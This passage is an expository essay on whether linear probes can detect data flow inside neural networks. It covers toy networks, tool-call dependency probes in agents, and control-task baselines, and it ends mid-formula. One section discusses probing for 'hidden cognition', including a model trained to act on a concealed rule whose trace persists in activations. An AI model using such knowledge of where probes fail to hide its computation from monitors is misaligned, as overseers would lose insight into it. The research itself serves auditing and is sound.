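# Whether probes can detect hidden data flow inside learned models

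## Data dependence, frozen readouts and two small networks

A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to find out what information they carry. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists probes for the board state in the game Othello, the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places. Data flow is a less obvious target because it is a relation, in which a value from one place is used to compute a value somewhere else. Compilers and security tools have long traced such relations through ordinary programs, but tracing them in a learned model is harder because the model's behaviour comes from numerical weights and there is no program text to follow. Tracing is useful in practice because software now passes user queries and retrieved documents through language models and acts on the result,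 so its auditors need to know which inputs reached the output.

### Data dependence

A data dependence holds between two places in a computation when one place uses a value that the other computed. Take a program of four lines:

```
1   x = read()
2   y = x + 1
3   x = 5
4   z = x + y
```

It has three dependence edges:

```
line 1 --(x)--> line 2
line 2 --(y)--> line 4
line 3 --(x)--> line 4
```

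Line 1 sets x and line 4 uses x, but there is no edge between them because line 3 overwrites x first. The user's number still reaches z through y. If the user types 7, y is 8 and z is 13. Matching variable names would therefore produce a graph with one edge too many.

*GraphCodeBERT* (2020) introduced a model of source code trained with data flow as an extra input. For an assignment x = expr, its data-flow graph has an edge to x from every variable in expr, whether or not that variable affects the result. If line 4 were z = x + y - y, the edge from line 2 would remain, even though changing y could not change z.

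*The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, by Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, distinguishes data dependences from control dependences. In the statement "if x > 2 then z = 3", x decides whether the assignment runs, but no value computed from x goes into z. Ordinary program analysis can make this distinction, but it is harder to make for language models, because much of an input's effect on an output comes from influencing a decision.

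### Two questions about a model

When a language model processes the four-line program, its activations may or may not encode the fact that line 4 takes y from line 2. We call this a represented dependence, meaning a dependence that belongs to the material and that the model may or may not represent. In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) asked an early version of this question, which was whether a probe can tell if the data-flow graph joins two tokens of a program by a "comes from" edge, a "computed from" edge or no edge. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) asked it about agents, which are language models that act by calling outside functions. In their graphs, an edge runs from call i to call j if the output of i supplies an argument of j. For example, if one call fetches a user's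 record and returns the identifier 123, and a later call uses that identifier to fetch an order, the later call depends on the earlier one.

Internal flow occurs within the model's own computation, when its output or a later activation depends on a given part of its input. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, study it at the points where a program calls a language model. The program fills the placeholders of a prompt template, and the analyst wants to know which placeholders the output reflects. In their running example, the model attends to both a query and a delimiter, each in its own placeholder, but only the query determines the answer. They count content as "reaching" the output if it is copied, translated or summarised, and also if it only determines a choice or a format, which a compiler writer would call control dependence. Non-interference is a much stricter test for the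 absence of flow. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, states it for networks as the requirement that inputs differing only in the secret part always give the same output.

The two questions can have different answers. A model instructed to reply "OK" to every program might encode every edge of the program, even though its reply depends on none of the lines. Conversely, a model asked for the value that line 3 assigns could copy the 5. Its output would then depend on line 3, but its activations need not encode the edge from line 3 to line 4.

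Lee and colleagues complain of a related confusion in the literature on linear representations, between how a representation forms (from input to activation) and how it is used (from activation to output). Probes give evidence about formation, which is part of the model's internal data flow. If a readout recovers an input bit from a hidden layer on fresh cases, and that bit varies independently of the rest of the input, then the hidden layer must depend on the bit. This does not show whether the model uses the bit to compute its output.

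A data flow is hidden when nobody can identify it just by reading the inputs and outputs, even if no one deliberately concealed it. For example, the flow from a retrieved document to a one-word verdict is hidden, while an output that quoted the document would reveal its source. Dependences between tool calls are often partly visible, because the same identifier tends to appear in both calls. Sun and Kazakov label an edge by looking for a string of at least four characters that the two calls share. A probe that recovers such an edge may have detected the dependence or only the repeated string, and most of the debate over probes is about how to tell which.

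### Hidden states and attention

"Hidden" has a second, purely technical use. The hidden state of a network is the vector of activations that it holds at one layer and one position, somewhere between input and output. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one such vector for each token position. Each layer adds its results to the vector and does not replace it, and for this reason the running total has the name residual stream. In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with normalization left out,

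$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Attention carries information between positions. At position t, an attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k from every position i up to and including t, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes the value vectors v in those proportions:

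$$a_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i .$$

If the scaled comparisons for two positions are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Xu and colleagues build on the fact that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. Hybrid models that replace some attention layers with state-space layers have a second way to do this. The reading mass of a span of tokens in a given head is the sum of the weights that a later position gives to those tokens. "Reading" here refers only to these weights and implies nothing about what the head does with the content.

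### Linear probes and two kinds of freezing

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool. They worked with image classifiers and attached to each layer k a classifier of the simplest kind,

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where h is the layer's activation vector and W and b are the probe's own parameters. The fitting minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the correct class falls. For a linear classifier this is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's gradients from reaching the network, so that taking the measurement would not alter the thing measured, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probe's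 error on validation images fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last.

No layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, because each layer computes its activations from the previous one. A probe that does better at greater depth therefore does so because the information is in a form it can use more easily. The paper illustrates this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but no human could interpret it quickly enough to escape the lion.

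For a yes-or-no property, the probe is a single score, w · h + b, with a threshold. For a relation between two places, researchers usually join the two vectors end to end and fit one linear score to the pair, as Troshin and Chirkova do, and Sun and Kazakov as well. The researcher collects activations for labelled cases, fits the parameters on some of them and reports the probe's performance on the rest. Pairs of calls from the same agent run share so much context that splitting them between fitting and testing would inflate the result, so Sun and Kazakov hold out one whole run at a time, repeating this 105 times.

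A held-out score still needs to be compared with a control. When Alain and Bengio ran probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Other common controls refit the probe to shuffled labels, or give it only the positions of the two items or only their surface text.

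"Frozen" has two senses in this literature. Sun and Kazakov call a residual stream frozen when the network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Xu and colleagues also freeze the readout. They fit a logistic regression once, on labelled calls, and apply it unchanged to calls from repositories not used in the fitting. Their readout takes attention weights as input, whereas most probes take hidden states. Strictly, the term "frozen readout" requires both the network's weights and the readout to stay fixed. A fixed readout is a harder test than a probe refitted for every new network, because the information must not only be linearly available but also lie in the same coordinates as before.

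Most of the scores in this field are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. For example, if two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score unrelated to the truth gets 0.5, however unbalanced the classes are, which is the main advantage over plain accuracy. In Sun and Kazakov's data, 843 of the 1,129 pairs of calls have no edge, so a rule that always answered "no edge" would be right 75% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

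Values below 0.5 mean that the ranking is backwards. Sun and Kazakov's probe scored 0.205 at the embedding layer, before any attention, and they note that reversing its sign would give 0.795. The reversed score is legitimate evidence that the layer carries some signal, but reversing the sign would not help when a frozen readout is in use, because finding out that the sign is wrong requires the labels.

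### Networks A and B

Two networks small enough to check by hand show how far a probe's score and the internal flow can diverge.

Network A takes two independent bits, p and s. Its hidden layer has three units, which hold p, s and s again, and its output is p + s - s. A probe with weight 1 on the second unit and 0 on the others recovers s without error, for an AUROC of 1. The output is always p, because the two copies of s cancel. Two paths of nonzero weights still connect s to the output, so an analyst who inferred from them that the output depends on s would be wrong.

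Attention permits this cancellation too, however contrived it may look. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any attention pattern, some heads with that pattern pass on no change at the position they attend to. One of their constructions pairs a head with a second head that has the same attention pattern and the opposite output.

Network B takes a bit s and a random bit r, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of s. The layer of interest holds two units: r itself, and m = s XOR r, which is 1 when s and r differ and 0 when they agree. The output is

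$$m + r - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m + r - 1),$$

where ReLU, a standard activation function, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. (The layer before can compute m from s and r by the same formula.) There are only four cases.

| s | r | m = s XOR r | m + r | ReLU(m + r - 1) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
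| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals the first in every row, so the output depends only on s. Yet r is independent of s by construction, and m is 1 half the time whether s is 0 or 1. A probe of either unit alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and a linear probe of both units together does no better. This is a one-time pad, with r as the key and m as the coded message. Interventions do expose the flow, because flipping m while holding r fixed flips the output.

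A readout can therefore be perfect when no information flows to the output, and at chance when the output depends entirely on that information. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that, for probes in general, high accuracy does not show that the model relies on the information, and low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple to extract it. The toy networks prove that such cases can exist, but they don't show how common these cases are in trained networks.

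Some evidence suggests that trained networks behave in roughly these ways. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had chosen the wrong candidate out of about 50. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739. This only loosely resembles network A, because a wrong answer shows that the correct value didn't decide the output, not that it had no influence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both patterns in vision transformers that count objects. It used patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another input and checks whether the prediction changes. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction even though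 probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer result only partly matches network B, because a weak probe score has many possible causes besides a masked bit.

### Three views

Researchers who work on probes and data flow can be placed, with some simplification, under three views.

A trained model encodes data dependences themselves, and a simple probe that beats its controls on held-out cases has found them. Sun and Kazakov argue this for tool calls.

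A high probe score shows only that the activations contain something correlated with the data dependence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the general point that being able to decode information does not establish that the model uses it.

Whether an output depends on an input is a fact about the function the network computes, and Wurm states such facts over all possible inputs. No score on a sample of activations can settle it, so flow must be established by analysing the computation.

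## The case that probes recover data flow

A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it cannot multiply two activations together, follow a rule with many branches or compare two strings. If it recovers the outcome of such an operation on new cases, the network must already have done most of the computation. This argument holds only if the probe is weak. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input, so its score would reflect the probe's own ability to learn the task.

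A commenter on Colognese's *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a post about computation that leaves no sign in a model's inputs and outputs, argues from computational difficulty. Suppose a model is given a large number n, the product of two primes, and a linear probe on its activations consistently returns the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. The remainder of n itself leaves both answers possible, so simple arithmetic on n won't produce the probe's answer. The commenter concludes that the model is doing a lot of the work of factorising n, since any work the probe has not done "must be done by the model".

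The commenter acknowledged that the probe might supply the last step and that the model need not represent the remainder as such. Another participant objected that the model might be computing something else that correlates with the answer. This objection is much weaker when the problem is hard enough, because any quantities whose weighted sum always gives the answer are nearly as hard to compute as the answer itself. It remains serious when the problem is easy or the probe is right only most of the time.

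*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) describes a small network that supports the argument well. The network must compute s = x₁x₂ + 1 and then sx₃ + 1 from three input numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With the inputs 7, 9 and 2, s is 14 and the answer is 29. The network takes six internal steps before answering and never outputs s, yet a linear probe on those steps recovered s with a confidence close to 1. No weighted sum of the inputs gives the remainder of a product, so the network must have computed s.

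Liang and Pan then used activation patching to test whether the answer depended on s. They changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and copied activations from the original run into the altered one. Copying at the marker that opens the internal steps restored accuracy to 100% in the best layer, and copying at the first internal step restored it to around 80%. Copying at the later steps did not restore any accuracy, although the probe could still read s there. On tasks with four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable.

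*An experiment on hidden cognition* tested the argument in 2024 with a rule too irregular for a linear probe to compute by itself. Each prompt began with a short description of a user. Training taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct to include the word "surprise" in its answer only for users who qualified under the rule. For example, an employed man qualified only if he had a doctorate, and a woman with a premium account only if her connection was secure. Before this training, a linear probe classified users correctly 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After training, a probe at layer 13 was correct every time. The probe was no more powerful than before, so the improvement must have come from the network.

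Further training removed the behaviour within about 200 examples, but a new probe was still right about 90% of the time, and 85% of the time after 10,000 examples. The activations still encoded something about the rule after it had stopped affecting the output. The post describes the 90% figure as hard to interpret, and I agree, since a probe could reach that accuracy even if the network encoded only part of the rule.

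### Tool calls in a customer-service agent

Sun and Kazakov extend this reasoning from single values to dependencies between function calls. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, as a customer-service agent in the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent answers requests by calling a simulated shop's functions. Of 120 tasks, 105 produced a run with at least two calls. These runs gave 1,129 pairs of calls, which a program labelled by searching for shared strings.

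For each call, Sun and Kazakov took the residual stream at the token just after the call ended and averaged it over seven layers, spread from the embedding to the last layer. They joined the averages for two calls into 10,240 numbers and fed these to a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. The model has already written the later call's arguments when these activations are read, so the probe detects an existing dependence rather than predicting a future one. On held-out trajectories, it had an AUROC of 0.869, with a 95% interval from 0.801 to 0.930. Single-layer probes did about as well from layer 14 of 64 onwards.

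A few lines of code can compute the labels exactly from the text, so this relation is not hard in the way factorising is. It is still hard for the probe, which never receives the text and cannot compare the two calls itself because its score is a sum of one term for each call. But a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.869 by using shortcuts, so the case depends on the controls.

| Predictor | AUROC |
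|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.869 |
| Nonlinear probe on the same activations | 0.866 |
| Text overlap, tool names and position | 0.830 |
| Tool names and position | 0.823 |
| Position alone | 0.792 |
| Untrained network plus position | 0.738 |
| Linear probe with shuffled labels (mean of 500 runs) | 0.491 |

The best of the 500 runs with shuffled labels reached 0.565. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to a new trajectory, so a score near 0.5 mainly shows that nothing leaked from the fitting data into the test.

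Position is a much more serious rival explanation. A retail agent usually finds the user, then fetches the order, then changes or cancels it, so five numbers describing where the two calls come in the sequence predict many of the edges. Sun and Kazakov measure what the activations add using the method of *Conditional probing* (2021), fitting one predictor on position alone and another on position and activations. Because both predictors have the positions, activations that only repeat that information produce no gain. The gain was 0.0775, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.127.

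On the same text, a probe given position and the activations of the same model with random weights scored 0.053 lower in AUROC than position alone. Sun and Kazakov add this to the trained model's gain of 0.0775 over position alone and attribute the total, 0.131, to training. The 0.0775 is the safer estimate, because the other 0.053 only reflects how much thousands of unhelpful inputs harm a predictor.

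Adding tool names strengthens the baseline further, and the activations add 0.0413 to it. When Sun and Kazakov compared only pairs with the same two tool names, the probe still separated edges from non-edges with an AUROC of 0.774. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't merely recognise which tools tend to go together, though position can still vary within such a group. Performance ranged from 0.639 for one tool pairing to 1.000 for another.

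The probe's smallest margin is over surface text. A predictor with 36 features, covering text overlap, tool names and position, came within 0.039 of the probe's score. An exact string search would score 1, because Sun and Kazakov used one to make the labels, so this control is not the ceiling they call it. For an auditor who has the transcript, the probe is a poor substitute for a search. The narrow margin is less damaging if the question is what the model represents, because a model that had worked out the dependences from the text would encode much the same information as a good summary of the text. Adding the surface features to the activations raised the score by only 0.001, which fits this reading.

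The nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, but this is weak evidence that the information is available in linear form, because the nonlinear probe had over ten million weights and only about 1,100 pairs to learn from. Sun and Kazakov also report that using one call instead of two, or one layer instead of seven, lowers AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08. A probe given only the later call must assign the same score to every earlier call that the later one might depend on. Much of the AUROC must therefore come from recognising calls that tend to reuse or supply values, and less from matching a call to its particular source.

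### Labels from shared text

To check that the probe had not simply learned to detect repeated strings, Sun and Kazakov tried a second labelling rule, which accepts an edge only if a complete identifier from one call's output appears in an identifier field of the later call. The rule kept 312 edges and dropped 102 that were based on partial matches. On the new labels, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.947 while that of position alone fell to 0.658, widening the gap to 0.289. If the probe had relied on accidental overlaps, removing them should have lowered its score. However, this comparison starts from 414 edges and the main experiment from 286, over the same 1,129 pairs, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

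Both rules still define a dependence as the reuse of a value. If the agent counts the items in an order and passes on the total, or makes a call only because an earlier one succeeded, neither rule records an edge. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge this limit, which matters here because a text search could find the edges that their rules do record. No one has tested whether the same probe would detect a dependence that no search could find, which is where a probe would be most useful.

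### Changing a value and emptying a response

Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the probe responds to the particular identifiers that pass between calls or to the pattern of which calls supply data to which others. In one experiment, they altered a single identifier in the middle call's output and let the agent continue. In another, they replaced that call's response with an empty one. They applied a threshold to the probe's scores to produce a graph, then counted the edges on which two graphs disagreed.

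Sun and Kazakov report the results as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Altering the identifier gave d = 0.06, and emptying the response gave d = 0.87. They conclude that the probe tracks the structure of the dependences rather than the values.

But the two figures measure different things. The 0.06 is based on the number of errors in the decoded graph, relative to the correct graph, before and after the change. The 0.87 is based on the distance between the two decoded graphs. Errors can disappear in one place and appear in another, so the first measure can stay at zero while the graph changes a lot. Emptying the response gives d = 0.00 on the first measure.

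The alteration was also a weak test. Later calls needed only 32 of the 120 altered identifiers, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more. Sun and Kazakov concede this and rest their conclusion on the contrast between the two experiments, but that contrast is weakened because the experiments used different measures.

They repeated the contrast on ComplexFuncBench, another tool-use benchmark, this time feeding the model a fixed record of correct calls so that it could not change its plan. Over 185 pairs of runs, d was 0.018 when they changed a value and 0.702 when they emptied a response. This design is cleaner, but the interval around 0.018 extends below zero, and a distance between graphs cannot be negative, so the same mismatch may be present.

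A fixed record also makes the near-zero result ambiguous. If the changed value is one that a later call uses, that call still contains the old value, so the text no longer shows the dependence. If a probe tracked the actual transfer of values, its output should change. A probe whose output stays the same may be detecting the agent's plan, as Sun and Kazakov believe, or only a regularity, such as agents generally using the result of a user lookup.

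### Longer chains and other benchmarks

A call can depend on another only through a third. For example, a cancellation may use the result of an order lookup, which itself used an identifier from a user lookup. Sun and Kazakov fitted a second probe to these indirect links, excluding pairs that also had a direct edge. On the 103 such links in the retail data, the probe's AUROC was 0.986, higher than for direct edges. Position alone scored 0.823. The gain over position averaged 0.155 across three random seeds, and was 0.134 on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different family.

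It would be surprising if a model encoded remote dependences better than immediate ones, and Sun and Kazakov warn that the comparison may not be fair, because the negative cases for indirect links are easier. The scores also rise with distance, to 0.995 for links of three or more steps, which suggests that the probe benefits from the overall shape of a trajectory. The decoded edges also do not form a coherent graph. When the probe found an edge from i to j and another from j to k, it also marked i and k as connected 31% of the time, compared with 43% if its decisions had been independent. This is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because the probe in this check looked for direct edges, which need not chain together. But it does mean that we cannot treat the decoded graph as a complete map of where values went.

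The evidence on direction is also mixed. Swapping the activations of the two calls reduced the direct probe's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.724. The probe's performance clearly depends on the order of the calls, but much of the signal remains after the swap.

Sun and Kazakov predicted that the gain over position would shrink on benchmarks where the order of calls already reveals the dependences, and they refitted the probe on several of them to check. The last two numerical columns below cover indirect links.

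| Benchmark | Direct edges, AUROC | Indirect links, AUROC | Position alone | Gain over position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail (three seeds) | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.82 | 0.155 |
| ToolHop | 0.854 | 0.966 | 0.805 | 0.161 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 0.849 | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.060 |
| TaskBench | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.891 | -0.02 |

The reported gains for ComplexFuncBench and TaskBench differ slightly from what subtraction would give. The results fit the prediction, but there are only four of them, and some of the pattern arises because AUROC cannot exceed 1, which leaves a probe less room to improve on a strong baseline.

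The TaskBench result deserves more attention than the trend. In TaskBench, the model writes out its whole plan at once, and the benchmark supplies the dependence graph, so the labels do not depend on text matching. The probe recovered direct edges well, which supports the claim that decodability does not come from the labelling rule. For indirect links, however, adding activations to position did not improve the probe's predictions.

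All of these results come from probes refitted to each benchmark. Sun and Kazakov also tested a strictly frozen readout by applying the probe fitted on retail trajectories, unchanged, to airline bookings. Its AUROC was 0.668, but the test contained only 14 edges in 16 trajectories, so the interval ran from 0.272 to 0.903, which is too wide to show whether the readout transfers. Predicting task failure from the agent's first two calls gave 0.616, slightly below the 0.653 obtained using position.

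### Patching and what the agent does next

Sun and Kazakov tested whether the rest of the network uses the dependences that the probe recovers. They assembled 80 pairs of trajectories that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one edge. In each pair, they replaced the activations at the source call in one trajectory with those from the other, the donor, and checked whether the probe's output moved towards the donor's graph. The output did so at every layer they patched from 14 upwards. They note that this is partly true by definition, since the patched activations are part of the probe's input.

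A better version of the test let the altered activations influence the rest of the computation and applied the probe at the later call, where nothing had been changed directly. Patching layer 57 moved the output towards the donor by 0.0082 on average, and in the right direction for 87.5% of the pairs. Patching layer 41 moved it the wrong way, by 0.0113, and patching layer 14 had no clear effect. On Llama-3.3-70B, two of the later layers gave positive shifts of 0.084 and 0.069, and an earlier one gave a negative shift. On the same model, the patch at the embedding layer, which was supposed to have no effect, produced an average shift of 0.080, though the interval included zero. These results give some support to the claim that information about dependences travels through the network, but the effects are small and inconsistent between layers.

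The patch never changed the agent's next tool call on either model. Sun and Kazakov therefore claim only that the information propagates, not that it controls behaviour. The null result does not prove that the agent ignores dependences, because the patch covered only one layer at one call, and later layers and positions could still attend to the original tool output in the context.

Behaviour did change in a related study, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), which probed for the graph of a logical proof. In this graph, an edge joins a premise to the conclusion drawn from it. The researchers gave Qwen3 models a set of facts and rules and one statement at a time, without the proof. They then fitted linear probes to predict how deep a statement lies in the proof, how far apart two statements are, and whether an edge joins them. The probes clearly outperformed versions given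 the statement without the facts and rules, a bag-of-words predictor, and a control with shuffled labels. The edge probe uses the absolute difference between two activation vectors, so it can do a little of the comparison itself.

Zhong and colleagues then interrupted Qwen3-4B partway through its reasoning, nudged its activations to bring the probes' output closer to the correct proof graph, and let it continue. They ran this three times on each of 121 problems the model had originally got wrong. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations ended in the right answer. One nudge raised this to 63, and three nudges at successive points raised it to 73. On problems the model had originally got right, the number of correct continuations hardly changed.

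This is more direct evidence that a model uses what such probes recover than the tool-call study provides, but it doesn't show that the graph itself is responsible. Zhong and colleagues mainly compared nudging the activations with leaving them alone, and they computed the nudges from the correct proof, which contains the answer as well as the dependences. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from information about the answer.

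## The case that probes read traces of a flow, not the flow

When a probe works on new cases, the activations must differ systematically between cases that have a property and cases that lack it. That difference may come from a computation that followed the dependence, but it may also have been present in the input, or the probe may have memorised its labels. The rest of the network may also ignore the difference, whatever its source. On this view, even if every score in the tool-call study is correct, the probe may not have found a data flow.

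### Properties already in the input

Relational databases make a clean test because they record explicitly which rows depend on which. In a table of orders, for example, the column for the customer's number is a foreign key, which links each order (the child row) to one row of the customer table (the parent row). In *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026) studied four copies of a small transformer that fills in masked cells of such databases, to find out which copies had learned to use the links. The copies had the same architecture, initial weights and training budget, but each trained on 1,000 artificial databases from a different generator.

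Linear probes for four properties scored at or near the maximum on a network with random weights. The properties were the type of data in a cell, the table it belongs to, the parent table its row links to, and the row's number of links (its degree). Training raised the scores by less than 0.014 at best, and it lowered them in two of the four trained copies of the network. Anyone who probed only the trained copies would have seen near-perfect scores and might have credited them to training.

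Residual connections explain most of this, because the input vector stays in the running total. After L layers, the total is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_\ell ,$$

where h₀ is the vector that represents the cell on entry and u is what each layer adds. A probe with weights w computes w · h₀ plus the contributions w · u. Suppose that cells from two tables start with scores of +1 and -1, and that all the layers together shift a score by at most 0.4. The probe can still separate the tables at the last layer, whatever the layers were computing. In this model, the input also includes the foreign-key links themselves, and the parent table and the degree follow directly from them.

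Dubey and colleagues propose a better target, a property that is missing from the cell's own input and must be computed across tables. For a cell in an order, this could be the customer's country, which only the linked row contains. Likewise, in the four-line program discussed earlier, the tokens of line 4 show that it uses x, but not whether that x came from line 1 or line 3. A probe for the source of x is therefore a better test than a probe for its presence.

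Interventions revealed a difference among the four copies that the probes could not. Dubey and colleagues shuffled the foreign keys of a real database, so that rows pointed to the wrong rows while every cell kept its value. The loss, which measures error on the masked cells, rose by 83.6% for the copy trained on data from the generator RelDiff and by 3.4% to 6.1% for the other three. The untrained network's loss rose about as much as those three (4.9%), because the keys determine where its attention can go.

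Switching off parts of the RelDiff copy showed the route the information took. The loss was 0.258 with everything working, 0.386 without the step that gathers child rows into their parent, and 0.453 without the step that gives a cell access to its parent row. Switching off both steps gave the same loss as switching off the access step alone, to six decimal places, so the gathering step must act through the access step. On another database, shuffling the keys lowered the loss by 0.112, so the copy depended on the links there too, but they made its predictions worse. The experiment trained only one copy per generator, so it cannot show how reliably another network trained on RelDiff's data would learn the same thing.

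An untrained network can do more than preserve its input. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches. The text listed the shapes and their numerical parameters but left out the designer's constraints. One linear probe classified the relation between two shapes into eight classes, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. Another classified the whole sketch as under-, well- or over-constrained, with labels based on a rough count of the ways the shapes could still move. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class, then averages across classes.

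| Predictor | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained networks | 0.475 to 0.546 | 0.676 to 0.690 |
| Linear probe, trained networks | 0.678 to 0.720 | 0.718 to 0.739 |

A linear classifier could barely predict a sketch's status from the raw numbers, but a linear probe on a random network came within about 0.05 of the score on a trained one. This complicates the argument that a network must have done whatever work a linear probe cannot do. The network probably did do the work here, but with weights that nobody had trained. Random nonlinear layers combine their inputs in so many ways that a weighted sum of the results can succeed where a weighted sum of the inputs fails. (The comparison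 is rough, because the networks received text and the classifier received numbers.)

For the relation between two shapes, trained networks scored 0.174 to 0.220 higher than untrained ones. Part of the trained networks' score came from the order in which the text listed the shapes. Shuffling that order lowered their score by 0.107 to 0.129, but they still scored higher than the untrained networks. Probe results therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network, and some hold up. Sun and Kazakov's tool-call result does, because their untrained network did worse than position alone.

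### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe with thousands of weights can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much it can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

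They also built a control task for a relation between words, which is closer to data flow. The real task was to find each word's grammatical parent. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given one of three arbitrary rules: always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The results below are percentage accuracies for probes of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations.

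| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | -0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered its selectivity by 21.5 points. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. The hidden-layer probe for grammatical parents learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learned grammar, so its 92.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve the selectivity of those with hidden layers.

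*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for unknown words. A probe that does badly on a control task could still exploit a different shortcut.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading result from a control task. A prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on the task, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the activations contribute nothing when the labels are random. A probe has to identify a word before it can recall the word's label, and it gets the word's identity from the activations. Control accuracy therefore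 depends on the layer as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang had seen a sign of this in ELMo, where the first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

The right control depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Sun and Kazakov's shuffling, by contrast,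 broke the link between labels and position, so it could not rule out this shortcut.

Conditional probing makes such comparisons precise. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, defines the measure as

$$\mathrm{Perf}_{\mathcal V}([R;B]) - \mathrm{Perf}_{\mathcal V}(B),$$

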